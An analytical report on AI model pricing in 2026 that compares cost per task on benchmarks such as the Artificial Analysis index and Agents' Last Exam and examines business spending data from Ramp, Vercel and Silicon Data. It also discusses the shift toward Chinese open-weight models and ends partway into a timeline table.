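### How Artificial Analysis measures cost

Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced its cost-per-task measure in June. It counts the input, cached and output tokens a model uses on the tests in its index, multiplies them by the model's prices, and averages the cost per task, giving more weight to the tests that count most in the index. The prices are either the developer's own or the median across the companies that sell the model. Artificial Analysis uses live measurements of each model's cache hit rate to decide how much input to price as cached.

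The measure includes failed attempts, so it is not the cost of a correct answer. The company measures ability separately with its Intelligence Index. The version it used in July combined nine tests into one score. GDPval-AA, in which a model works as an agent to produce documents and other files for realistic office tasks, had the largest weight, at 20%. Tests of command-line work and customer service in banking made up another 30%. The rest covered difficult academic questions, scientific programming, physics, long documents and factual knowledge, including how often a model invents an answer.

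Most developers let customers choose how long a model reasons, with settings such as "low", "high", "xhigh" and "max". Artificial Analysis usually reports results at the highest setting. On GDPval-AA, Claude Opus 5 used about eight times as many output tokens at max as at low, so a cost per task means little unless the setting is also given.

The next table shows results from July, before OpenAI's cuts. Most come from Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). Terra's cost comes from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026).

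| Model and setting | Index score | Cost per task | Fixed job at list price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (max) | 60 | $2.75 | $2.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (max) | 59 | $1.04 | $1.10 |
| Kimi K3 (max) | 57 | $0.94 | $0.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 56 | $1.80 | $1.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (max) | 55 | $0.55 | $0.55 |
| GLM-5.2 (max) | 51 | $0.32 | $0.23 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (xhigh) | 51 | $0.26 | $0.21 |
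| GPT-5.6 Luna (max) | 51 | $0.21 | $0.22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April version (max) | 44 | $0.04 | $0.06 |

At those settings, Kimi K3 cost about half as much per task as Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and a third as much as its Fable 5. Kimi K3 was only 10% cheaper than Sol, compared with 45% on the fixed job. Sol makes up most of the difference by using fewer tokens. It wrote about 15,000 output tokens per task, fewer than most models of similar ability.

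The Chinese model GLM-5.2 was the cheapest at a score of 51 until the second week of July, when two cheaper American models, Luna and Muse Spark 1.1, came out. This was three weeks before OpenAI cut Luna's price.

The price cuts reduced the American models' costs further. Luna's cost per task fell from $0.21 to about $0.04 if it kept using the same number of tokens. Sol's August discount would bring its cost per task to between $0.69 and $0.83, depending on the mix of tokens. That is less than Kimi K3's $0.94, although Kimi K3 was still 25% cheaper on the fixed job.

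Which model costs less also depends on the type of work. Artificial Analysis has a separate test, AA-Briefcase, in which a model works on business projects with thousands of source files. Kimi K3 took nearly an hour per task on this test and cost more to run than Opus 4.8, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026).

### DeepSeek's six-cent task

The largest difference in cost per task in the August coverage was between DeepSeek's new V4 Pro, released on 13 August, and Claude Opus 5. ifeng reported the next day that V4 Pro scored 53 on the Intelligence Index at $0.06 per task, while Opus 5 scored 63 at $2.34, 39 times as much.

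The six-cent figure was out of date within days because DeepSeek raised its prices on 17 August. The same task would then have cost $0.09 to $0.36 off-peak and $0.18 to $0.73 at peak times, depending on the mix of tokens. Opus 5 would still have cost 3 to 26 times as much as V4 Pro, down from 39 times.

Ten points is also a large difference in ability, more than the gap between Fable 5 and GLM-5.2 in July. Opus 5 was expensive even among American models of similar ability, since Sol scored 61 in the same comparison and had cost about $1 per task in July.

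### Did Opus 5 and Kimi K3 cost the same?

According to a summary by the Chinese news site 观察者网, the Financial Times wrote on the day of ifeng's report that Artificial Analysis had found Opus 5 and Kimi K3 similar in both performance and cost per task "at corresponding settings". That seems inconsistent with Opus 5's cost of $2.34 per task, about two and a half times the $0.94 that Artificial Analysis had measured for Kimi K3.

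The difference comes from the settings. *Claude Opus 5 vs Kimi K3*, from Artificial Analysis, gives September results for all five Opus 5 settings. Artificial Analysis had made its tests harder by then, so scores are lower and costs higher than in August.

| Model and setting | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (low) | 39 | $1.10 |
| Kimi K3 (max) | 44 | $2.00 |
| Claude Opus 5 (medium) | 45 | $2.19 |
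| Claude Opus 5 (high) | 48 | $3.61 |
| Claude Opus 5 (xhigh) | 50 | $4.88 |
| Claude Opus 5 (max) | 51 | $5.86 |

At its medium setting, Opus 5 scored one point more than Kimi K3 and cost 10% more per task. At max, it scored seven points more and cost nearly three times as much. The Financial Times was probably comparing Kimi K3 with Opus 5 at medium. In September, medium cost 37% as much as max. If the proportion was the same in August, Opus 5 at medium cost about $0.87 per task, close to Kimi K3's $0.94.

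The two reports are therefore compatible. Kimi K3 was much cheaper than Opus 5 at its best, but a customer who only needed Kimi K3's level of ability could get it from Anthropic for about the same total cost, even though Anthropic charged two thirds more per token.

### Luna and V4 Flash

The Financial Times also reported that after OpenAI's 80% price cut, Luna matched V4 Flash in performance but still cost nearly twice as much per task. Artificial Analysis (2026) had found a slightly larger cost difference on 31 July, when V4 Flash scored 50, one point below Luna at max, and cost about 60% less per task, which would make Luna about two and a half times as expensive.

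The fixed job is a good guide here, since it cost 2.2 times as much on Luna as on V4 Flash in early August. Artificial Analysis attributed much of V4 Flash's advantage to cached input, which DeepSeek priced 98% below new input, while most of the industry discounted it by 90%. Axios compared V4 Flash with the much more expensive Opus 4.8 and calculated a 99% discount from output prices alone (28 cents against $25). The discount in cost per task is about the same, although Opus 4.8 scored six points higher on the index.

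Willison (2026) thought V4 Flash might be the best value of any model at the time. It lost its clear cost advantage over Luna when its prices rose on 17 August. The new off-peak prices were high enough to close most or all of a two-to-one cost gap, and at peak times Luna was cheaper for the same work.

### OpenAI's 99% claim

When OpenAI cut Luna's price, it claimed that Luna outperformed Fable 5 on the Agents' Last Exam benchmark "at an estimated cost per task nearly 99% lower". In *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) describe building the benchmark from projects that professionals had already completed, often over days or weeks. Tasks include turning a company's annual report into structured financial data and finding out why a payment system has failed. An agent works on a virtual computer with the relevant software, and a program then checks its files against a hidden reference.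 Most tasks are private, to keep developers from training models on them, and about 150 are public.

OpenAI's percentage follows from a figure it had published three weeks earlier. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reported scores of 50.3% for Luna and 40.5% for Fable 5, and estimated that Luna cost about a sixteenth as much. After an 80% price cut, a sixteenth becomes an eightieth, which is 98.75% less. OpenAI simulated these costs from the way its models behave in normal use rather than measuring them on real bills, and it warned that actual results could differ substantially.

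The public leaderboard provides a check. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*, published by a company that helps fund the benchmark, lists these results:

| | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks fully completed | 30.3% | 25.7% |
| Average score, with partial credit | 49.4% | 48.7% |
| Estimated cost of the whole test | $235 | $4,340 |
| Input tokens | 1.4 billion | 2.7 billion |
| Output tokens | 4.2 million | 10.4 million |

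At these costs, Luna was 95% cheaper than Fable 5, short of the 99% OpenAI claimed. But the $235 evidently reflects Luna's old price. At the new price, Luna could have cost that much only if about four fifths of its input was new text, which is unlikely for an agent that keeps rereading its own record. The 80% cut lowers the cost to $47, which is 98.9% less than Fable 5's and supports OpenAI's claim about cost. Fable 5 used about twice as many tokens as Luna, and each token cost roughly ten times as much before the cut and fifty times as much after it.

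Luna's performance advantage over Fable 5 is much less certain. Luna leads in average score by only 0.7 points on the leaderboard, compared with 9.8 points in OpenAI's results. It fully completed about seven more tasks than Fable 5 out of about 150, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fable 5 did better on the hardest group of tasks, completing 7.9% against Luna's 2.6%, though the gap is only a few tasks. Snorkel AI also warns that Anthropic may have served a less capable variant of Fable 5 during the test, so Fable 5's results may be too low.

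The two models also used different software to work with files and tools. Luna ran in OpenAI's Codex and Fable 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code. The choice of software can matter more than the gap between the models. An older model, Claude Opus 4.7, completed 21.1% of the tasks in Cursor CLI and 13.8% in Claude Code.

Fable 5 is also easy to beat on cost, since it had the highest bill on the leaderboard. Opus 5 completed 32.2% of the tasks, slightly more than Luna, for $1,108, a quarter of Fable 5's cost. Luna does well against the Chinese models, which are a more relevant comparison here. Kimi K3 completed 28.3% for $606. MiniMax's M3.1 Flash had the best Chinese result, completing 29.6% for $91. The leaderboard did not include V4 Flash, which cost less per task than Luna in Artificial Analysis's tests.

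List prices can be misleading. GLM-5.2 cost $1,086, much more than Kimi K3, although its list price is less than half of Kimi K3's and it used about the same number of tokens. Judging from the token counts, caching appears to have worked for nearly all of Kimi K3's input but only about half of GLM-5.2's. If so, GLM-5.2's bill included hundreds of millions of tokens charged at full price that the model had already processed.

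### The cost of a successful task

The leaderboard makes it possible to work out what a success costs. GPT-6 Luna attempted the whole test for $21. With 150 tasks, that is 14 cents per attempt. It completed a quarter of them, so each success took four attempts:

*$0.14 ÷ 0.25 = $0.56*

Three quarters of this amount went on failed attempts. Claude Opus 5.5, which had the highest success rate on the leaderboard, completed 38.2% of the tasks at $8.93 per attempt. Each success therefore cost an average of $23.39, about 42 times as much as with GPT-6 Luna.

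These sums include only the price of tokens. In practice somebody has to check each result, because the firm does not know in advance which ones are good. Suppose a check takes 20 minutes and costs $20. A success with GPT-6 Luna now costs:

*($0.14 + $20) ÷ 0.25 = $80.56*

With Opus 5.5, it costs:

*($8.93 + $20) ÷ 0.382 = $75.73*

The higher-priced model now costs slightly less overall, because the firm pays for fewer checks. This is true whenever a check costs more than about $16.50. The table applies the same method to other models.

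| Model | Tasks completed | Cost per attempt | Cost per success | With a $20 check of each attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 25.0% | $0.14 | $0.56 | $81 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, after the cut | 30.3% | $0.31 | $1.03 | $67 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash, in Claude Code | 29.6% | $0.61 | $2.06 | $70 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 32.2% | $2.12 | $6.58 | $69 |
| Kimi K3, in Kimi Code | 28.3% | $4.04 | $14.28 | $85 |
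| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38.2% | $8.93 | $23.39 | $76 |
| GLM-5.2 | 20.4% | $7.24 | $35.49 | $134 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 25.7% | $28.93 | $112.58 | $190 |

Fable 5 costs 200 times as much per success as GPT-6 Luna before the cost of checking is included, but little more than twice as much afterward. Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Luna differ by a factor of 25 on token costs alone, and checking brings their total costs within about 5% of each other. For work that needs careful checking, even a large price cut therefore saves a firm little, and a model that fails less often can be worth a much higher price.

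The method assumes the firm can replace a failed task with a different one. Often the firm needs that particular task done, and the model may fail again for the same reason. If an employee does each failed task by hand for $200, the average cost of a finished task, including the attempt and the check, is about $170 with GPT-6 Luna, $167 with Kimi K3 and $153 with Opus 5.5. Token prices then hardly matter, and the firm saves the most with the model that completes the most tasks.

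### Measurements from September to December

Artificial Analysis changed its index several times in the autumn, adding AA-Briefcase and harder programming tests and dropping several older, easier ones. Since October, the index has had nine tests, covering office work, coding, science and general knowledge in equal parts. The same model therefore has a different score and cost in each version, as the next table shows. All results use the max setting, apparently including those from August.

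| Version of the index | Claude Opus 5 | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, August version |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | 61, $2.03 | 57, $0.94 | – |
| Mid-August | 63, $2.34 | – | 53, $0.06 |
| September | 51, $5.86 | 44, $2.00 | 36, cost not listed |
| November | 44, $11.82 | – | 23, $1.77 |

Anthropic did not change the price of Opus 5 in this period, but the model's cost per task rose almost sixfold because the tests required more work. Comparing the July figure for one model with the November figure for another would therefore be misleading.

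V4 Pro's cost rose thirtyfold from August to November, while Opus 5's rose fivefold. The harder tests affected both models, so DeepSeek's price increase probably explains most of the difference. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* puts that model's cost at 6.7 times that of V4 Pro, down from 39 times in August. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813の知能、性能、料金の分析* uses DeepSeek's peak price, and at the off-peak price Opus 5 would cost about 13 times as much as V4 Pro. V4 Pro's score also fell further behind Opus 5's, from 10 points lower to 21 points lower.

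Other Chinese models did better. In September, Artificial Analysis gave Zhipu AI's new GLM-5.3-Flash and OpenAI's Terra the same score, 42, but GLM-5.3-Flash cost $0.25 per task and Terra cost $1.40. Luna scored 38 and cost $0.18. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 vs Claude Sonnet 5* lists Claude Sonnet 5 with a score of 38 at its max setting and a cost of $0.51 per task at its low setting. GLM-5.3-Flash therefore scored higher than Sonnet 5 at max and cost about half as much as Sonnet 5 at low. This is stronger evidence that Chinese models are good value than The Business Times' comparison of GLM-5.2 and Sonnet 5.

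The best American models had no close Chinese rival in that version of the index, so they competed on cost with each other. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 53, but Astra cost $3.26 per task and Fable 5.1 cost $7.63. The difference was smaller in coding tests, where Astra cost about 60% as much per task as Fable 5.1, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). In mid-November, after GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol were released, Artificial Analysis reported that they offered the lowest cost at most levels of ability.

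A newer version of Agents' Last Exam has 122 public tasks. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* gives output tokens but no costs, so the last column below multiplies those tokens by each model's list price, using the off-peak rate for DeepSeek.

| Model | Tasks completed | Output tokens | Cost of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 43.4% | 8.5 million | $85 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 21.5 million | $430 |
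| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6% | 5.1 million | $255 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41.8% | 5.5 million | $28 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 36.1% | 9.3 million | $6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 26.2% | 17.4 million | $77 |

Output is often the smaller part of the bill. It made up about a fifth of Kimi K3's cost in the older version of the test. Counting output alone, Kimi K3.1 Pro cost a fifth as much as Opus 5.5 and completed as many tasks. Terra completed nearly as many, and its output cost a third as much as Kimi K3.1 Pro's. Terra also completed far more tasks than GLM-5.3, which has a slightly lower list price than Terra for output but a 40% higher one for input.

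Switching reasoning off can also lower the price per attempt. With reasoning off, GPT-5.6 Luna used only 1.1 million output tokens, but it completed 5.7% of the tasks.

In the newest results, a Chinese model scores almost as high as the American flagships. Snorkel AI lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 47.5%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 46.9% and "Qwen 4", presumably Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, at 46.7%. The gaps are smaller than one task in 122. At list prices, the fixed job of 100,000 input and 20,000 output tokens costs $1.60 on either American model and $0.24 on Qwen4-Max. The price difference in actual use depends on how many tokens Qwen4-Max needs, and there is no published cost per task for it yet.

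## What businesses paid and which models they used

American businesses paid OpenAI and Anthropic an average of 68 cents per million tokens in early September 2026, down 41% from a peak of $1.15 in March, according to *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, a newsletter from Ramp, which sells corporate cards and bill-payment software. Silicon Data and Vercel, which cover more developers, also recorded large falls over the summer. All three measure effective prices, and a good part of the decline came from customers choosing cheaper models rather than from price cuts.

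### How an average falls without a price cut

Suppose a firm sends 100 million tokens a month to a model that costs $5 per million and another 100 million to one that costs $1. It pays $600, or $3 per million tokens on average. If it moves half of the expensive work to the cheaper model, the expensive model's share drops from a half to a quarter, and the average becomes:

*(0.25 × $5) + (0.75 × $1) = $2*

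The average has fallen by a third, although neither price has changed. The bill has also fallen by a third, to $400.

The firm could reach the same average without moving any of its existing work. If it adds 200 million tokens of new work on the cheaper model, it again pays an average of $2 per million, but its bill rises to $800. The average price can therefore fall even if customers haven't dropped an expensive model.

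Ramp calculated that the price businesses actually paid per million tokens in April varied widely by model: $0.07 for GPT-5 nano, $0.40 for Claude Haiku 4.5, $0.62 for Sonnet 4.6, $1.00 for Opus 4.6 and $1.42 for GPT-5.5. A firm that moved from Opus to Sonnet at those rates saved 38% per token.

These amounts are far below list prices because of caching. Sonnet 4.6 costs $3 for input and $15 for output, so an average of $0.62 means roughly nine in ten tokens were cached input, assuming the usual 90% discount. The average falls further as agents reread more of their own records. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) quotes OpenRouter co-founder Chris Clark, who gives this as one of the reasons prices have declined.

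### Prices at OpenAI and Anthropic

Ramp takes its price data from Token Spend Management, a product that imports usage and billing records from AI providers. Ramp developed it with more than 1,300 businesses that manage over 100 trillion tokens a month, according to *Ramp launches AI token spend tool for finance teams* (Bacudo, 2026). The effective price covers only OpenAI and Anthropic, so if a firm moves work from Claude to DeepSeek, those tokens drop out of the average.

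Ramp warns that these businesses don't represent all of its customers' AI spending. They have chosen a tool for controlling AI costs, which Ramp says can cut monthly spending by 12%, so they are probably quicker than most firms to switch to something cheaper.

*The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that OpenAI's effective price fell 38%, to $0.48, from 1 August to early September, and Anthropic's fell 22%, to $0.90. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, attributed the overall decline to both price cuts and customers "trading down". Ramp hasn't published how much each contributed, but the dates give some indication of this.

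OpenAI cut the prices of Luna and Terra on 30 July, so a fall measured from 1 August should mostly exclude those cuts. Its only later cut to an existing model was a discount on Sol, which lowered input prices by 20% and output prices by 33%. Even a firm that used only Sol would have saved less than 38%. Some of the fall must have come from customers moving to cheaper models, including the newly cheap Luna, or from more caching.

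Known changes to list prices explain even less of Anthropic's fall. Ramp and Roytburg both mention price cuts Anthropic had announced but don't name the models. The cancelled increase for Sonnet 5 left its price the same, and Fable 5.1, which has cheaper cached input, came out only about a week before Ramp published the figures. Roytburg notes that Anthropic's price had spiked after Fable 5 launched and then gradually fallen back to about 90 cents, its lowest level since June. Customers apparently tried the expensive model and then used it for a smaller share of their work.

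The most capable models' (Opus, Fable and Sol) share of tokens fell from a peak of 53% in August to 45% by early September. Businesses told Ramp they were setting company-wide defaults to keep employees from using those models for ordinary work. Terra and Sonnet were the main gainers, so much of the switching was to other OpenAI and Anthropic models.

The next table adds the latest readings from Ramp. The August figures follow from the percentages above.

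| Effective price per million tokens | 1 August | Early September | Week to 25 September | Week to 23 October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | about $0.77 | $0.48 | $0.80 | $0.46 |
| Anthropic | about $1.15 | $0.90 | $0.73 | $0.61 |
| Both | – | $0.68 | $0.76 | $0.56 |

OpenAI's average was higher than Anthropic's in late September, possibly because customers were trying GPT-6 Astra, which launched that month at $10/$50. OpenAI's average fell 42% over the next four weeks, during which the company released GPT-6.1 Sol, with cached input at half the previous price.

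Revisions may explain some of the movement, since Ramp updates its series as records arrive. In October, Phillips gave the peak as $1.22 in late February instead of $1.15 in March. Ramp's April average of $0.72, published with the prices of individual models, doesn't fit either version well and may come from a different calculation.

In September, Ramp reported that the top 1% of firms, which account for about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's business revenue, had cut their monthly AI spending per employee by 9.7% in August, to $7,205. Press coverage treated the cut as a warning sign. Ramp has since raised the August figure to $8,568, which is more than it originally reported for July, so the cut may not have happened.

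The evidence for a slowdown in total spending looks stronger. Kharazian told Phillips that token spending had been flat for two months while usage kept rising, which he had not seen before. In the four weeks to 23 October, the number of tokens rose 37.1% and spending rose 8.9%. Spending per token therefore fell by about 21%, less than the 27% fall in the table. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) also gives a monthly fall of 21%.

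New kinds of work may also be lowering the average price. Customer service and support teams' share of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. Kharazian considers their work well suited to fast, cheap models. If a firm adds a customer service chatbot that runs on Luna, the average price it pays falls even if its engineers still use Opus.

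### Prices across the wider market

Silicon Data, which publishes price indexes for AI computing, calculates the average price of a million tokens each day by combining developers' prices with the usage it observes on routing services and hosting networks. Its *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* covers more than 200 open-weight models, including Chinese ones, and 120 proprietary models.

The index peaked at $2.07 in late May. It fell to $0.97 on 31 August, its lowest since its launch in late 2025, according to the Chinese financial news agency 财联社's *Token支出指数，自峰值已腰斩* (2026). It must have recovered a little afterwards, because Phillips reported in October that it had just fallen below $1. By 21 November it was $0.65, down 69% from the peak.

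Silicon Data says the index can fall because developers cut prices, customers use cheaper models, or the set of models in the index changes. It doesn't publish how much each one contributes. Its customers can see separate indexes for open and proprietary models. If the proprietary index had fallen as fast as the main one, a move from American to Chinese models could not be the main reason for the decline.

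The November readings suggest that changes in usage can affect the index more than changes in list prices over a short period. On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra at 20% less than its predecessor, and the index fell from $0.79 to $0.65 in the next four days. No model already on sale is known to have had a large price cut that week. Customers can change models within days, and a model may also have entered or left the index.

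YipitData's *What Can Nearly 2 Quadrillion Annualized Tokens Tell Us About LLM Pricing* (2026) found that prices fell only 6% between January and the end of May. The market research company used two sources, which together covered about 150 trillion tokens a month. One was a panel of companies that buy AI through cloud services such as Amazon's Bedrock and spend about $20 billion a year on cloud computing. The other was OpenRouter, which mostly serves software developers and startups.

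YipitData reported prices for OpenRouter and the cloud customers separately. On OpenRouter, the average price had already fallen about 15% by the end of March. YipitData found no meaningful change in prices among the cloud customers, which were sending a growing share of their tokens to expensive models.

It also found a much larger fall, of 39%, between July and December 2025. Prices fell 44% on OpenRouter and about 20% at the large cloud providers. YipitData linked the falls to xAI and Zhipu AI gaining share on OpenRouter and Google gaining share in the cloud, so switching between providers was already lowering average prices well before the summer of 2026.

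### How much of the fall was switching

Vercel's data most clearly separate the effect of customers switching models from the effect of price cuts. Vercel hosts websites and applications, and its AI Gateway passes requests from customers' software to many different models. Vercel values every request at the model developer's list price, excluding private discounts, so its average can change only if list prices change or customers use a different mix of models and tokens.

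| Month (2026) | Change in average price | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | – | 11% | under 4% |
| May | almost +20% | – | under 4% |
| June | about 0% | 29% | under 4% |
| July | −13.6% | 36% | 8.6% |
| August | −23.2% | 56% | 14% |

The average price in August was only about a fifth lower than in April because of the increase in May. The May and June changes come from Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index — July 2026* (2026). The August figures come from Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026) and Vaughan-Nichols's *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026).

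Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index — August 2026* (2026) attributes all of July's 13.6% fall in the average price to changes in which models customers used. If customers had kept June's mix of models, the average price would have stayed about the same. This fits the dates, since OpenAI did not cut its prices until 30 July.

Much of that choice was about which models to use for new work. Token use grew 59% in July, while spending grew 37%. OpenAI's average price on the gateway fell 42% in a month because 85% of its additional tokens went to GPT-5 nano, a very cheap model from the previous year.

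The median team's cost per token fell only 2.9%. A quarter of teams cut theirs by more than 30%, but another quarter paid at least 20% more per token, mostly teams that had been using very cheap models. Some teams switched to cheaper models and others to more expensive ones, and three in four of the larger teams changed at least a tenth of their mix of models.

For August, a rough calculation gives a similar answer. If July's average price is 100, the shares in the table put open-weight tokens at about 24 and all others at about 143. Suppose those two prices had stayed the same in August and only the shares had changed:

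*(0.56 × 24) + (0.44 × 143) = 76*

That is a fall of 24%, almost exactly what Vercel reported. The calculation uses rounded shares and assumes Vercel did not change its definitions between the two reports. Still, it suggests that the move to open-weight models accounts for nearly all of the fall in the first full month after OpenAI's July cuts. The average token from the other developers cost about 5% more than in July, so heavier use of expensive models must have cancelled out any savings from those cuts.

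In the July data, Vercel's open-weight category consisted of the Chinese developers DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu AI, so Vercel's customers were giving Chinese models a much larger share of their work. By October, open-weight models were processing over 70% of tokens, according to *Vercel-Index* (2026), a short item from the German technology publisher heise online.

Google's share of the gateway's tokens fell the most, from nearly 40% in April to 11% in July, while DeepSeek's rose from less than 1% to a quarter. The change was concentrated in consumer products such as personal assistants, where a cheap model is often good enough.

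Anthropic collected 65% of July's spending with 30% of the tokens. Its average token cost 4.4 times as much as other companies', up from 3.4 times in June. Customers who wanted a very cheap model had to look outside Anthropic, because even Haiku cost about two thirds of the gateway's average price. GPT-5 nano cost a sixth of the average, and DeepSeek's V4 Flash cost a sixteenth.

Vercel's customers can change models by editing one line of code. Firms that have long contracts or have spent months testing their current model would probably switch more slowly.

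### Chinese models on OpenRouter and Ramp

Eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in the month before Liu wrote for The Business Times were Chinese. But Chinese models had the largest share of spending in only seven of nearly 30 task categories, and American models led in most of the others. In July, Axios found that the top five developers by weekly tokens were all Chinese: Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Zhipu AI. By early November, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash alone had 24.8% of OpenRouter's tokens, according to *LLM支出指数周降7% 成本拐点显现 AI算力需求持续攀升* (2026), a brief item on the Chinese financial website 中财网.

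In August, only 3.6% of businesses on Ramp used a platform that offers open-source and Chinese models. Among those that paid for AI, the share was 6.4%, up from 4.5% in January. In September, 43.8% of businesses on Ramp paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, while 0.3% paid DeepSeek directly.

OpenRouter ranks models by tokens, so a developer who runs a cheap model all day adds billions of tokens to its ranking. Ramp instead counts each firm once, whether it spends $20 or $2 million.

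Suppose a firm sends 90 million tokens to a Chinese model through OpenRouter, at $0.10 per million, and 10 million to Claude through Anthropic's own API, at $1 per million. Chinese models account for all of its tokens on OpenRouter and 90% of its tokens overall, but 47% of its spending ($9 of $19). Ramp would count the firm as both an Anthropic customer and a user of a routing platform.

OpenRouter and Ramp also have different customers. OpenRouter has more than 8 million users worldwide, many of whom use it to compare prices and try new models. Large companies often buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, or through a cloud provider, and OpenRouter's rankings don't include those purchases. Michigan Public's *AI tokens could become the kilowatt-hour of the AI age* (2026) describes a study of 380 trillion OpenRouter tokens, about 2% of monthly global AI usage. Ramp covers more than 85,000 American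 businesses, most of which use AI much less intensively. The median firm that paid for AI spent $15.70 per employee in September.

Neither source measures American businesses' use of Chinese models very well. Ramp uses payments to routing platforms as a proxy, but these platforms also sell American models, so Ramp thinks the true share is probably lower than 3.6%. But the proxy also misses firms that download a Chinese model and run it themselves or use one through a general cloud provider.

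These customers also matter more to the AI companies than their share of firms suggests. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* found that businesses on such platforms spent a median of $248 per employee in June, about 23 times the median for all AI buyers. Their spending had risen 21% in a month. If these firms moved most of their work to Chinese models, OpenAI and Anthropic would lose far more than 3.6% of their business revenue.

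They had not done so by June. Of the businesses on these platforms, 93.2% also paid Anthropic, 85.8% paid OpenAI and 96.4% paid at least one of the two. Ramp concluded that firms were using the cheaper models alongside the American ones rather than in place of them. However, a firm that had moved half its work away from Claude would still count as an Anthropic customer.

Chinese models account for a much smaller share of spending on OpenRouter than of usage. Fortune (2026) put Anthropic's share at about 12% of tokens but roughly half of all spending. On those figures, Anthropic's tokens cost about seven times as much on average as those from all other providers.

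xAI, another American company, grew fastest on Ramp in the autumn. In October, 6.3% of businesses paid xAI, which Kharazian calls SpaceXAI, up 2.2 percentage points in a month. That increase was several times the share of businesses that paid DeepSeek in September.

### Buyers' accounts

Individual buyers can explain details missing from the totals, such as which jobs they moved to other models and which they didn't. Li Jianian, the Los Angeles entrepreneur whom Liu interviewed, moved some of his Claude Code tasks to GLM-5.2. "There's no need to use the most expensive model for everything," he said. He runs the model on a local server, so OpenRouter and Vercel would not record those tokens, and Ramp could at most record a drop in his Claude spending.

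Cheng Xiao, the video creator in Chengdu, switched from Claude to another American product because he lost his account, not because of price.

Airbnb was an early example of a large American company using a Chinese model. In October 2025, its chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for its customer service agent because the model was good, fast and cheap. Airbnb kept using models from American developers, including OpenAI. Chesky's comments about Qwen came nine months before Kimi K3 came out and concerned only customer service.

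Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and the delivery company DoorDash are harder to use as evidence because it is unconfirmed what either company switched or kept. AP (2026) opened a July story about the spread of Chinese models in the United States with Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian.

Other companies have cut back without any known move to Chinese models. Roytburg reported that Microsoft had cancelled Claude Code subscriptions, and that Amazon and Meta had shut down internal leaderboards ranking employees by token use. In August, PYMNTS's *Anthropic Customers Switch to Cheaper Models Ahead of IPO* (2026) described customers using cheaper alternatives to Anthropic's most powerful model, which could include Kimi K3 but could equally be Terra or other Claude models.

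Cases like these don't show how common switching is. Journalists look for people who have switched, because a company renewing its contract with OpenAI is rarely news. If 3.6% of Ramp's 85,000 businesses use a routing platform, that is about 3,000 firms, enough to supply many examples even though more than 96% don't use one. The accounts also rarely include amounts. Even Li's estimate that GLM-5.2 is good enough for 70% of his work doesn't show what share of his tokens or spending he moved.

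### Why firms stay with American models

YipitData inferred from what the cloud customers in its data bought that they cared more about reliability, performance, governance and trust in the supplier than about a low price per token. Governance here includes a company's rules about which suppliers may handle its data and who answers for mistakes. YipitData did not ask the companies for their reasons. Its data end in May, before the release of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so some of those companies may have changed their minds since.

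Data security is a reason for caution about using a Chinese developer's own API, because the customer's text goes to that company's systems. The concern is weaker for open-weight models, which a firm can run on its own servers or use through an American host. Fortune (2026) lists control over data among the attractions of Chinese open-weight models, since firms can be more confident that nobody is using their data to train a competing product. But the firm has to pay for the hardware or find a host it trusts.

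Performance matters most in programming, where businesses spend most of their AI money. In October, engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department. On Vercel, DeepSeek processed nearly a third of coding tokens in July, but Anthropic received more than 80% of the money. Developers apparently gave DeepSeek a lot of routine work and paid Anthropic for work where a failure would cost more than the tokens.

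The most capable American models have also kept most of the spending on Ramp. Opus, Fable, Sol and Astra accounted for 69.5% of it in October, up from 67.7% in September.

Customers are not especially loyal to one company. Kharazian told Phillips that billions of dollars of business spending can move between providers when a new model comes out. American models are also not always the more reliable choice. When Fable 5 returned to Vercel in July after its three-week suspension, its daily usage recovered to almost exactly its earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams using it that month were new to it.

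## Whether Chinese competition caused the cuts

DeepSeek had been selling V4 Flash at $0.14/$0.28 for two months when OpenAI announced Luna at $1/$6 in late June 2026, so a cheap Chinese model was evidently not enough to keep OpenAI's prices down. Five weeks later OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80%. Chinese competition may well have contributed to the cut, but OpenAI also faced cheaper American rivals and customers who objected to their bills, and its serving costs were falling.

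### The order of events

| Date (2026) | Developer | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 22 May | DeepSeek | Makes a temporary 75% discount on V4-Pro permanent |
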